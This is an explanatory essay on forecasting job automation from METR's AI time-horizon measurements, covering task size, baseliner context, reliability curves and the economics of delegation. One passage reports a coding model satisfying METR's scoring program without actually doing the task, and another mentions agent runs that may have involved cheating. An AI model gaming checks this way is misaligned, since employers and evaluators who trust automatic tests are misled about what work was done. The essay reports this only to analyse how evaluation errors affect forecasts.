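Suppose each step takes a person ten minutes. Raising success on a step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the job that AI completes half the time from 11.5 hours to about 115, which is more than three doublings. Someone who tested only the ten-minute steps would see almost no progress. (If failure is equally likely in every minute of work, this is the constant-hazard model of AI reliability.)

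The picture changes if the AI can notice its mistakes. Let c be the chance that it detects a failed step, and suppose it then tries that step once more. The success rate for each step becomes

q = p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p at 95% and c at 80%, q is 98.8%. The chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%, and the number of steps the AI completes half the time rises from 14 to 57, about two doublings, even though its first attempts are no better. Allowing unlimited retries raises the 20-step figure only to 81%, because the remaining failures are mistakes the AI never noticed. In this model, better checking therefore helps much more than extra attempts.

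Real work can be harder or easier than these assumptions imply. Someone may not notice a mistake in a client's opening balance until 30 steps later, when correcting it means redoing everything since. But failures also tend to occur together, which makes pⁿ too low. A system that handles half of all clients' books perfectly and misunderstands the other half from the start would succeed at 50 percent of steps and also complete 50 percent of 100-step jobs, whereas the formula gives a chance of practically zero.

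### How small the pieces should be

A person can join the pieces instead, but this takes more time as the pieces shrink. Suppose an accountant divides the 160-hour job into 15-minute pieces and spends 20 minutes on each one, briefing the AI and checking the result. The 640 pieces would take her 213 hours, longer than doing the job herself. With eight-hour pieces, she would have only 20 to manage, and spending two hours on each would take 40 hours. This supports forecasters who expect longer horizons to make large projects practical, since each doubling halves the number of pieces a person has to join. A forecaster who treats the 15-minute steps as the task will therefore predict automation of the job years too early.

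Very small pieces may not be easier for AI. Because of the flat stretch Fithian found in METR's data, moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so the forecasting formula gives them the same wait of 3.3 doublings. If the pattern holds outside software, counting a short conversation as five minutes or 20 makes little difference, but the choice between one return and five years of returns still matters.

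People who set up AI agents already have to decide how much work to hand over at once. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 descriptions of agent skills, which are files of instructions for a particular function or workflow, from public code repositories. They compared the meaning of these descriptions with that of nearly 18,000 O*NET task statements. They prefer skill files to chat records as evidence of delegation, partly because one task can spread over several chats.

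Matching skills to O*NET statements doesn't show how much work counts as one task, because a skill for entering figures and a skill for producing a whole tax return could both resemble the same statement. But the results suggest a limit to how far work can be divided in advance. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones had fewer matching skills. Lee and colleagues suggest that tasks in these better-paid occupations may be hard to specify beforehand, or that the professionals can choose how quickly to write their work down as procedures.

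For most occupational tasks, the best unit is probably the work from assignment to handover. A client can use a finished tax return without repeating the work, and a manager can use a report in the same way. Timing the whole span includes the work of combining the steps, which a list of steps leaves out, and separate deliverables still count as separate tasks. This approach works less well for someone whose job is to keep a team or a system running. A forecaster can time the individual decisions and repairs, but deciding what needs attention next has no handover and no obvious length.

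## Whose working time is measured

How long a task takes depends on who does it, even when its start and handover are clear. An accountant who has kept a client's books for ten years might need two hours for a tax return that would take an accountant new to the client all day. METR bases its time horizons on low-context workers, meaning skilled people who are new to the project, while estimates for occupational tasks mostly describe people who already know the job. A forecaster who compares the two directly will predict automation too early, possibly by more than a year.

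### The people METR timed

METR hired contractors to attempt nearly all the tasks that take a minute or more. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. It paid bonuses for completing tasks and for speed. About 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced 286 successes that METR could use.

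Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work. This may help explain the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, which take a single step, in a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. On the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, which are among the longest tasks, an AI agent succeeds if it matches the average score of contractors who worked for seven to nine hours. Those contractors could use AI tools, so agents may have to match a higher score than unaided people would have reached.

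The incentive to abandon slow tasks also lowered the contractors' success rates. If METR calculated the contractors' time horizon as it does for AI, it would be about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that time horizon artificially low.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that forecasters should compare AI with human success rates. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so requiring AI to succeed half the time at every length sets a standard that people don't meet on long tasks. Judged against the baseliners, AI would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. This comparison is fair for contractors who are free to quit, but employees usually can't drop a difficult assignment for an easier one.

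### Times that nobody measured

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that last eight hours or more. METR had measured times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated durations. The original suite had far fewer tasks of that length, but six had measured times. The estimates in the original study came from the lengths of similar tasks and from trial runs that didn't follow the strict timing rules.

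These estimates can be far off. Barry recalls hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. This figure is second-hand, but it gives an idea of the possible error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out over many tasks. But if METR misjudged most long tasks by a factor of three in the same direction, forecast dates would move by almost six months, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months.

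Cotra cites the guessed durations as one reason horizons for the newest models are so uncertain. The problem is probably worse for the reported 40-hour horizon, which depends on the much longer tasks METR added in November 2026.

### How much the errors matter

METR had to make several choices about how to turn attempts into durations. In its January 2026 note, METR defends these choices as reasonable but says consistency mattered most. ErnestScribbler tested some of the alternatives in November 2026. The table shows the results as changes in forecast dates, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

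| Change to the human times | Effect on AI time horizons | Effect on forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary mean of successful attempts, not the geometric mean | About 25% longer | 5 weeks earlier |
| Take failed attempts into account | 28 to 47% longer | 6 to 9 weeks earlier |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4 months earlier or later |

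The first row comes from METR and the others from ErnestScribbler. The doubling time barely changed in his variations, but he has asked METR for data to check whether it gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would distort the doubling time. Suppose a typical professional would match the recorded times on one-hour tasks but take twice as long on 40-hour ones. Going from one hour to 40 is 5.3 doublings on METR's scale but 6.3 in the professional's time, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would be three months in the professional's time.

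None of these calculations accounts for familiarity with the project. The contractors were all newcomers, so the differences between them can't show how much faster someone who knew the project would have been.

### The test on METR's own code

In a very small test, Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of context. They made six tasks from five recent issues in one of METR's own code repositories, splitting one issue in two. The maintainers, the engineers responsible for the code, completed all six tasks. Contractors' times are available for four.

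| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| Complete half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

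The smallest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor's correction to the statistical routine still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractor worked on a slightly different version of the two-part issue.

Three AI models from 2024 then tried the same tasks at least five times each, and the maintainers scored every solution from 0 to 1 as if they were reviewing a colleague's work. The next table compares the models' average scores on the four tasks with the scores predicted from their time horizons, using first the maintainers' times and then the contractors'. The predictions assume a typical curve of success rate against task duration, on which the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

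| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times predict the models' scores much better than the maintainers' times do. The clearest example is adding comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes. By that measure the task should have been easy for o1, but none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts.

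Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the average scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates. The manual scoring may also explain some of the shortfall, since METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques that the code used, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The contractors' times might therefore have matched the models' results partly by coincidence.

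### Converting an employee's time

Suppose a newcomer takes k times as long as an experienced employee, and D is the employee's time for a task. The formula for the wait then becomes:

years until the task is within reach = τ × log₂(k × D / H₀)

If k is between 5 and 18, a task that takes an employee eight hours counts as 40 to 144 hours on METR's scale. Leaving out k makes the forecast 8 to 15 months too early if time horizons double every 3.6 months, or 16 to 29 months too early if they double every seven months.

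Adding a fixed amount of time may be a better correction than multiplying by a constant ratio. In METR's test, the ratio varied more than threefold, while the extra time was always between 64 and 93 minutes. This suggests that the contractors needed roughly 80 minutes to learn about the code, whether the fix took five minutes or 20. If so, an eight-hour task would take a newcomer about nine hours and 20 minutes.

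Another comparison by Kwa and colleagues supports this reading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, and its annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Four issues that they expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues used for that category. Two issues in the one-to-four-hour category took the contractors an average of 2 hours and 12 minutes, slightly more than the two hours used for that category.

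The two corrections affect long tasks very differently. The table assumes a 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months before and after that date. The ratio of 12 is roughly the geometric mean of the four ratios in METR's test.

| Experienced employee's time | Date without correction | Date with 80 minutes added | Date with time multiplied by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | July 2024 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
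| 8 hours | March 2026 | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| 160 hours | June 2027 | June 2027 | July 2028 |

For a ten-minute task, either adding 80 minutes or multiplying the time by 12 delays the forecast automation date by about a year. For a four-week project, adding 80 minutes barely changes the date, but multiplying by 12 still delays it by more than a year.

Adding time fits the evidence better, but the amount to add won't be 80 minutes everywhere. Kwa and colleagues point out that junior engineers often take weeks to start contributing at a new company. If a task depends on background knowledge that takes two working weeks to learn, the added time is 80 hours. The right amount depends on how much someone must learn before starting, which may have little to do with how long the work then takes.

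If newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time on each task, progress also looks faster when measured in an experienced employee's time. Suppose the extra time is 80 minutes. A 90-minute horizon in newcomer time then equals ten minutes of the employee's time, and a three-hour horizon equals 100 minutes, so the horizon doubles once in newcomer time but more than three times in employee time. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons based on the annotators' estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. They suggest that the annotators underestimated how long newcomers need for the easiest issues, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short.

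METR's baseliners were probably much better than the average software engineer, which may partly offset their unfamiliarity with the code. An average employee might therefore not be 5 to 18 times as fast as a baseliner, even on familiar code. METR's maintainers may also be unusually fast, since METR gives employees of AI laboratories as an example of engineers who would beat its baseliners. So a correction based on METR's own staff could be too large for an ordinary company.

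### Freelancers, new hires and veterans

A firm can use METR's scale almost unchanged to forecast when AI could do a self-contained job that it now sends to freelancers. It should enter the hours a new freelancer would need, including time spent reading the brief. If the firm usually hires the same freelancer, her hours already reflect what she has learned about the firm, so a forecast based on them needs a correction.

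New employees start out much like METR's baseliners but get faster as they learn. An employer comparing AI with a new hire in their first week can use the time a newcomer takes to do a task. Using that time to decide whether AI can substitute for someone who will stay five years would make AI look too good. The new hire's speed after the first few months matters more for that decision.

The full correction is needed when AI would replace a veteran. It also applies to most of the available duration estimates, including those from workers with at least six months in their occupation, although knowing an occupation isn't the same as knowing one employer's files. On short tasks, AI must also meet a demanding standard to save veterans time, because checking its work takes time. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution. If they could do the job themselves in five minutes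 and had to redo every failure, AI would save them time only if it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. The real threshold for a five-minute fix is probably lower, because easy tasks were quicker to review than the average.

### Giving AI the missing context

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't have. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs and know where to look in the code and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An AI agent can read the code and old bug reports, probably much faster than a contractor, but the organisation's priorities may not be written down.

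Agents from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to use even the information they had. In one task, they typically guessed the addresses for requests to a piece of software and opened the document explaining how to send them only after getting an error. The longest horizon has grown about 60-fold since o1. If the contractors' times are the right measure, a model with a 40-hour horizon should now succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the four tasks from METR's repository. METR could check this by repeating the experiment with new issues, some of which depend on unwritten decisions.

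Kwa and colleagues suggest that the problem might largely disappear once the time horizon reaches one month, or 167 working hours. New hires finish much of their onboarding in about that time, so an AI system that can do a month of work might also be able to learn a job as they do. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month around July 2027. However, METR's test tasks can't confirm this suggestion because they are self-contained.

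Whether an AI system remembers what it learns also matters. An employee who spends 80 hours learning a job can then do eight-hour tasks for years without relearning it. For an agent that starts from nothing each time, an eight-hour task becomes an 88-hour task, which is about three and a half doublings longer. At the faster pace, an agent that has learned the job and keeps reliable notes could therefore take over the eight-hour tasks about a year earlier than one that starts from nothing.

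## How reliable the work must be

An agent that has learned a job may still make mistakes too often to be useful. The 50% time horizon is the length of tasks that AI fails half the time, and much paid work requires a higher success rate. Requiring a higher rate shortens the horizon and delays the forecast date, by an amount that depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. The rate a job requires depends mainly on how quickly someone can check the work and how much harm a missed error would do.

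### Converting between success rates

The success–duration curve gives the conversion directly. If b is the fall in log-odds for each doubling of task length, the horizon at a success rate p is

H(p) = H(50%) / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%, which is 2.43 doublings shorter. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, so they fall by b = 1.39 / 2.43, or 0.57, each time task length doubles. At 99% the log-odds are 4.60, so the horizon is 4.60 / 0.57, or about eight, doublings shorter than at 50%. This divides it by 268, leaving about 36 seconds. The same curve gives 11 minutes at 90%, where the log-odds are 2.20, and two seconds at 99.9%.

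These figures are fragile because the curve has only two parameters, so a fit can't adjust its top and bottom separately. METR warns that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model gets no worse at anything. METR (2026) also tried other reasonable ways of modelling the data. Most lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and they often raised the 80% horizons. If a better model of the data put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two hours for 50% and 40 minutes for 80%, both well within METR's margins of error, the implied 99% horizon would rise from 36 seconds to about three minutes.

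The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could instead mean a shorter horizon. If shortening a task from 30 minutes to 2 barely raises this model's success rate, its 90% horizon may be closer to 2 minutes than to 11.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. If that rate of failure, or hazard, is h, the chance of getting through t minutes is

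p = exp(−h × t)

Solving for t gives −ln(p) / h. Dividing the horizon for p by the horizon for 50% removes h:

H(p) / H(50%) = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the horizon by about ten. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

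The model is the earlier formula pⁿ with very small steps, and it too assumes that an agent can't recover from mistakes. Ord plotted his curve against METR's data for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve. But it overestimates horizons at high success rates. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, whereas the measured ratio was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.19 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

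Hamilton (2026) tested a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical statisticians use for failures whose risk changes over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 0.5^((t / H(50%))^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. This persuaded Ord to give up his constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now puts the typical k at about 0.6.

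The table shows how far each curve shortens the horizon. The logistic column uses b = 0.6, METR's average for its original suite.

| | Logistic, b = 0.6 | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% one | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 90% horizon | 1/13 | 1/7 | 1/23 |
| 99% horizon | 1/200 | 1/69 | 1/1,160 |
| 99% horizon if the 50% one is 40 hours | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
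| Delay from 50% to 99%, at 3.6 months per doubling | 28 months | 22 months | 37 months |

The data rule out the constant hazard more clearly than they distinguish the Weibull curve from the logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but differ at the extremes. With the rounded values in the table, the Weibull 99% horizon is about one-sixth of the logistic one, while Ord puts it at one-twentieth. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

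The 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of 17, but the forecast dates differ by only 15 months. If the horizons doubled every seven months, the delay would be between three and a half and six years.

All of this assumes that requiring a higher success rate adds a fixed delay, which is true only if the shape of the curve stays the same as models improve. It has mostly stayed the same so far. Kwa and colleagues measured doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, and Hamilton found no clear relation between k and how capable a model is. Claude Opus 4.5 may be an exception. It had a very long 50% horizon for its time but only an average one at 80%. Ord could not explain this, because the model's estimated k was similar to that of other models.

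### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

METR considers it impossible to measure a 99% horizon directly with its present tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and Time Horizon 1.1 has only 228 in total. Even with 300 tasks, an agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three, and could easily fail one or five by chance. If the tasks were too alike, they might also leave out the kind that the agent fails in actual use. Many would have to be very short, and METR finds such tasks harder to design and time.

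Faulty tasks are an even bigger problem. If two percent of the tasks are broken or unfair, no agent can score above 98 percent, and every model's 99% horizon is zero. When METR reviewed failed runs for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found problems with seven of the 170 tasks, or four percent. Leaving them out lengthened the model's 50% horizon by 28 percent, to 3 hours 28 minutes. An error of that size is tolerable in a 50% horizon, but the same seven tasks would make a 99% horizon meaningless.

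### Tasks that AI always does, never does or sometimes does

GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. If only a task's length and the AI's ability affected the result, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were.

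This greatly reduces the value of retrying. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in its mixed third, and that someone can recognise a good result.

| Attempts | At least one success if every task is a coin toss | At least one success with GPT-5's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% |

After one failure, the model's next attempt has only a 17 percent chance of success, because most failures come from tasks the model never completes. Trying a different model may work better. METR calculated that using the best-performing agent for each task would give a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that this figure is much too high, because it picks the luckiest agent after the fact and may include some runs in which the agent cheated. The result still suggests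 that other models can do some of the tasks that one model never completes.

Consistent results also make delegation easier, because a manager who learns which tasks AI always gets right can hand those over with little checking, long before the average success rate for tasks of that length gets near 99 percent. But six successful runs are weak evidence that AI always gets a task right, since an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 53 percent chance of six successes in a row. METR's runs also repeat exactly the same task, while real tasks vary, as when next month's tax return has different figures, so real work is probably less predictable than the 83 percent suggests.

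The unanimous results also help explain why k is below 1. Hamilton takes it to mean that agents become less likely to fail in each further minute as they get further into a task. Ord had suggested in 2025 that k could also be below 1 because some tasks are easier per minute than others, and the long tasks that an agent completes tend to be the easy ones. The risk averaged over the suite would then appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. The consistency of repeated runs favours Ord's explanation, because if all tasks had the same constant risk, agents would succeed about half the time on every task near the horizon. The difference matters when splitting up a project. If agents do become less likely to fail as they work, with a k of 0.6, one agent would complete a task twice as long as its horizon 35 percent of the time, while two fresh agents doing half each would both succeed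 only 25 percent of the time. A single agent has no such advantage if the tasks merely differ in difficulty.

### When handing over saves time

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. Take first the case in which the worker always notices. She hands over a task that would take her L hours, spends C hours briefing the AI and checking the result, and redoes the task herself if it is wrong. Her expected time is

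C + (1 − p) × L

This is less than L when

C < p × L

So AI saves her time if its success rate is higher than C / L, the checking time divided by the time it would take her to do the work. If a two-hour report takes 15 minutes to check, AI has to succeed more than 12.5 percent of the time. At 50 percent, she spends 75 minutes on average and saves 45. The same rule applies to a retry, using the chance that the next attempt succeeds. With GPT-5's mixture, that chance is 17 percent after one failure, so a second attempt is worthwhile only if checking takes less than 17 percent of the time the task would.

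A 50% horizon is therefore a more sensible standard than it first appears, at least for work that is quick to check. It is still too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. For example, METR's maintainers would have needed a success rate above 70% on five-minute fixes, because review took up most of the time they could have saved.

METR estimates that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and fully understanding AI-written code takes more than 10 percent of the time a person would need to write it. If so, even an AI that never failed would speed up work in those areas less than tenfold, unless people stopped checking the code in detail.

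The next table applies the rule to a 40-hour horizon and METR's average curve. It assumes that checking takes five minutes plus 10 percent of the task's length and that the worker is as new to the project as METR's baseliners.

| Length of the task | AI's success rate | Time to check | Share of the worker's time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 6 minutes | 39% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 17 minutes | 79% |
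| 8 hours | 80% | 53 minutes | 69% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 4 hours 5 minutes | 40% |
| 160 hours | 23% | 16 hours 5 minutes | 13% |

The gain from using AI is largest for tasks that take a few hours. AI almost never fails at ten-minute tasks, but checking its work takes up most of the time it saves. Success on a 160-hour task saves weeks but is rare. A forecast based only on when the horizon passes a task's length would miss both effects.

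### Errors that nobody notices

The rule changes when some failures get past the check. In software, for example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes satisfied METR's scoring program without doing the task. METR's reviewers marked those runs as failures, but an employer who relied on automatic tests alone would have accepted them. Counting them as successes would have raised the model's horizon by 42 percent, to 3 hours 50 minutes.

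Let d be the share of failures that the check catches, K the cost of a missed failure, expressed in hours of work, and e the rate at which the worker makes such errors herself. Handing over is then better when

C + (1 − p) × (d × L + (1 − d) × K) < L + e × K

Two occupations show how much this matters. All the figures are invented.

| | Graphic designer: a poster for an event | Hospital pharmacist: checking a patient's new prescriptions against her other medicines |
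|---|---|---|
| Time to do the task (L) | 4 hours | 20 minutes |
| Time to check AI's work (C) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Failures that the check catches (d) | 90% | 80% |
| Cost of a missed failure (K) | 8 hours | 500 hours |
| The worker's own error rate (e) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate AI needs | 11% | 99.3% |

The designer can see most faults at a glance, and missing one means a reprint. The pharmacist would have to repeat much of the reasoning to find a mistake, and a missed drug interaction could put the patient in intensive care. The pharmacist's work fits METR's description of tasks that need a success rate of 98 percent or more because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

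On METR's average curve, AI reaches an 11 percent success rate on a task about three and a half doublings before its 50% horizon matches the task's length, and 99.3 percent more than eight doublings afterwards. If one task requires 11 percent success and another of equal length requires 99.3 percent, their forecast dates could therefore be about three and a half years apart, even with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Few other choices in the method change a forecast date by as much.

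The low figure for posters needs care, since at 11 percent the designer still makes almost all of them herself. To say when AI could do the work with nobody checking, set C and d to zero. The rule becomes

1 − p < e + L / K

AI's failure rate can acceptably exceed the worker's by up to the time saved divided by the cost of an error. AI would need to succeed 99.8% of the time on the pharmacist's task, but only 49% of the time on the poster. The ordinary 50% horizon is therefore about right for the poster, provided that the client will accept replacing half of the posters.

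### Human error rates and employers' standards

The worker's own error rate can matter as much as AI's. If the pharmacist missed one problem in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the success rate AI needs when its work is checked would fall from 99.3% to about 95%, and the forecast date would come a year earlier. A forecaster who requires a 99% success rate from AI should therefore first find out whether people achieve it.

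Tests give only a rough answer. METR's baseliners completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their hazard were constant, they would have completed 25 percent of three-hour tasks and less than half a percent of 12-hour ones. Ord points out that they completed more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks. His own constant-hazard prediction for that length, 6.25 percent, is too high because he halves the success rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it. Hamilton estimates a k of 0.37 for people, lower than for any leading AI model, and takes this as a sign that people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord notes that the difference could also come from averaging over people of very different ability.

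These figures don't measure how often an employee delivers faulty work. Some baseliners gave up, which an employer would notice at once. The fitted curve also breaks down at high success rates, where it would put the baseliners' 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second. Audits of finished work, such as counts of corrected tax returns or of prescriptions that a second pharmacist stopped, would be a much better guide to e than any test of this kind.

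Employers' standards also involve quality, which a count of successes and failures hides. The survey by Mertens and colleagues counted minimally sufficient answers as successes. Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) judged the results by the stricter standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for an employee.

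A score of 65 percent here means that the work met about two-thirds of the requirements, not that it was acceptable two-thirds of the time. Suppose an article has to meet ten requirements and AI meets each one 65 percent of the time. If failures were independent, only about one article in 75 would meet all ten. The true share would probably be higher because failures tend to cluster, and an editor can often repair an article that falls short on two or three points. But a forecaster who enters 65 percent as p in the delegation rule would greatly overestimate how many articles Epoch's editors would accept.

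## Whether progress in software carries over to other occupations

METR's headline time horizon comes mostly from software work, whereas the articles and graphics in Epoch AI's tests involve little programming. Forecasting when work in law or nursing can be automated requires knowing AI's time horizon in that field and how quickly it doubles. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree on whether AI's gains in problem-solving will extend beyond mathematics and programming, and most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from those two fields.

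### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR used public scores to estimate time horizons for nine benchmarks. They covered contest mathematics, science questions, competitive programming, bug fixes, computer use, video questions, robot arms and Tesla's self-driving software. Several had no timed human attempts, so METR had to get task durations from other sources.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Result |
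|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | A three-hour exam divided among 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest | Doubling about every 3 months |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, from one researcher's practice for job interviews | Horizon similar to METR's own software tasks |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | Length of recorded demonstrations, increased because people succeed only 72% of the time | Horizon of about 2 minutes |
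| Self-driving (Tesla) | Distance between driver interventions, converted to minutes | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Video questions (Video-MME) | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

Some benchmarks had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to fit a curve. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software suite, then found the horizon that would produce the observed score. When METR tried this method on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25 percent.

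*Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (Orban, 2025) reproduces METR's announcement, which gives a median doubling time of about four months and a range from 2.5 to 17. The study itself puts Tesla, the slowest, nearer 20. In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes, but in computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor tools may explain part of that gap, since more than 75 percent of the failures examined in the OSWorld study involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, a test of web browsing that gives them the content of each page as text.

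The time-horizon method didn't fit video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline puts the model's 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires no more steps than one about a short video.

METR excludes a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than 28 percent. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by only about 8 percent. Short written work in most occupations would therefore have no usable time horizon under METR's rule.

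### A shorter horizon and a slower trend

A forecast can be adjusted more easily for a shorter horizon than for a slower doubling rate. If AI's time horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles at the same pace, the field is log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings behind software.

| How many times shorter the horizon is | Doublings behind | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling | Lag at 7 months per doubling |
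|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 36 months | 70 months |

METR's statement that computer use was about two years behind software follows from the same calculation with a four-month doubling time. At that faster pace, even a field with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter than software's would reach software's current level within three years.

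A different doubling time distorts the forecast much more. Suppose the software horizon is 40 hours, the horizon in another field is 100 times shorter, and a task in that field takes 160 hours. The other field's horizon is then 24 minutes and must double 8.6 times to reach 160 hours. That takes about two and a half years if it doubles every 3.6 months, but more than 12 years if it doubles every 17 months.

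METR describes the growth rates as generally similar, which is fair for most of the computer-based benchmarks but not for the whole range, since a horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold in a year and one that doubles every 17 months grows 1.6-fold. METR also had little data on fields with short horizons, and says it doesn't know whether they will catch up or stagnate. Researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, which would make fast growth look more common than it is.

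The Tesla data show the slowest growth, and they came from actual driving instead of a benchmark. But they cover only one company's product, so they are weak evidence that AI progress is slow in real-world settings generally. METR thinks Waymo, a rival that has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

Computer use offers a cleaner test. Its time horizon was two minutes in March 2025, and if it doubles every four months, it will reach about an hour in November 2026. A new measurement well below an hour would show that a field can fall further behind software even when all the work happens on a computer.

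### What chess would have predicted

Chess is the standard example of why progress in one field may not carry over to others. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu that converts the playing strength of chess programs into time horizons. By this measure, programs in the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days, and modern ones have horizons of decades. A forecaster who took chess as typical of mental work would have wrongly expected computers in the early 1990s to do a day's office work.

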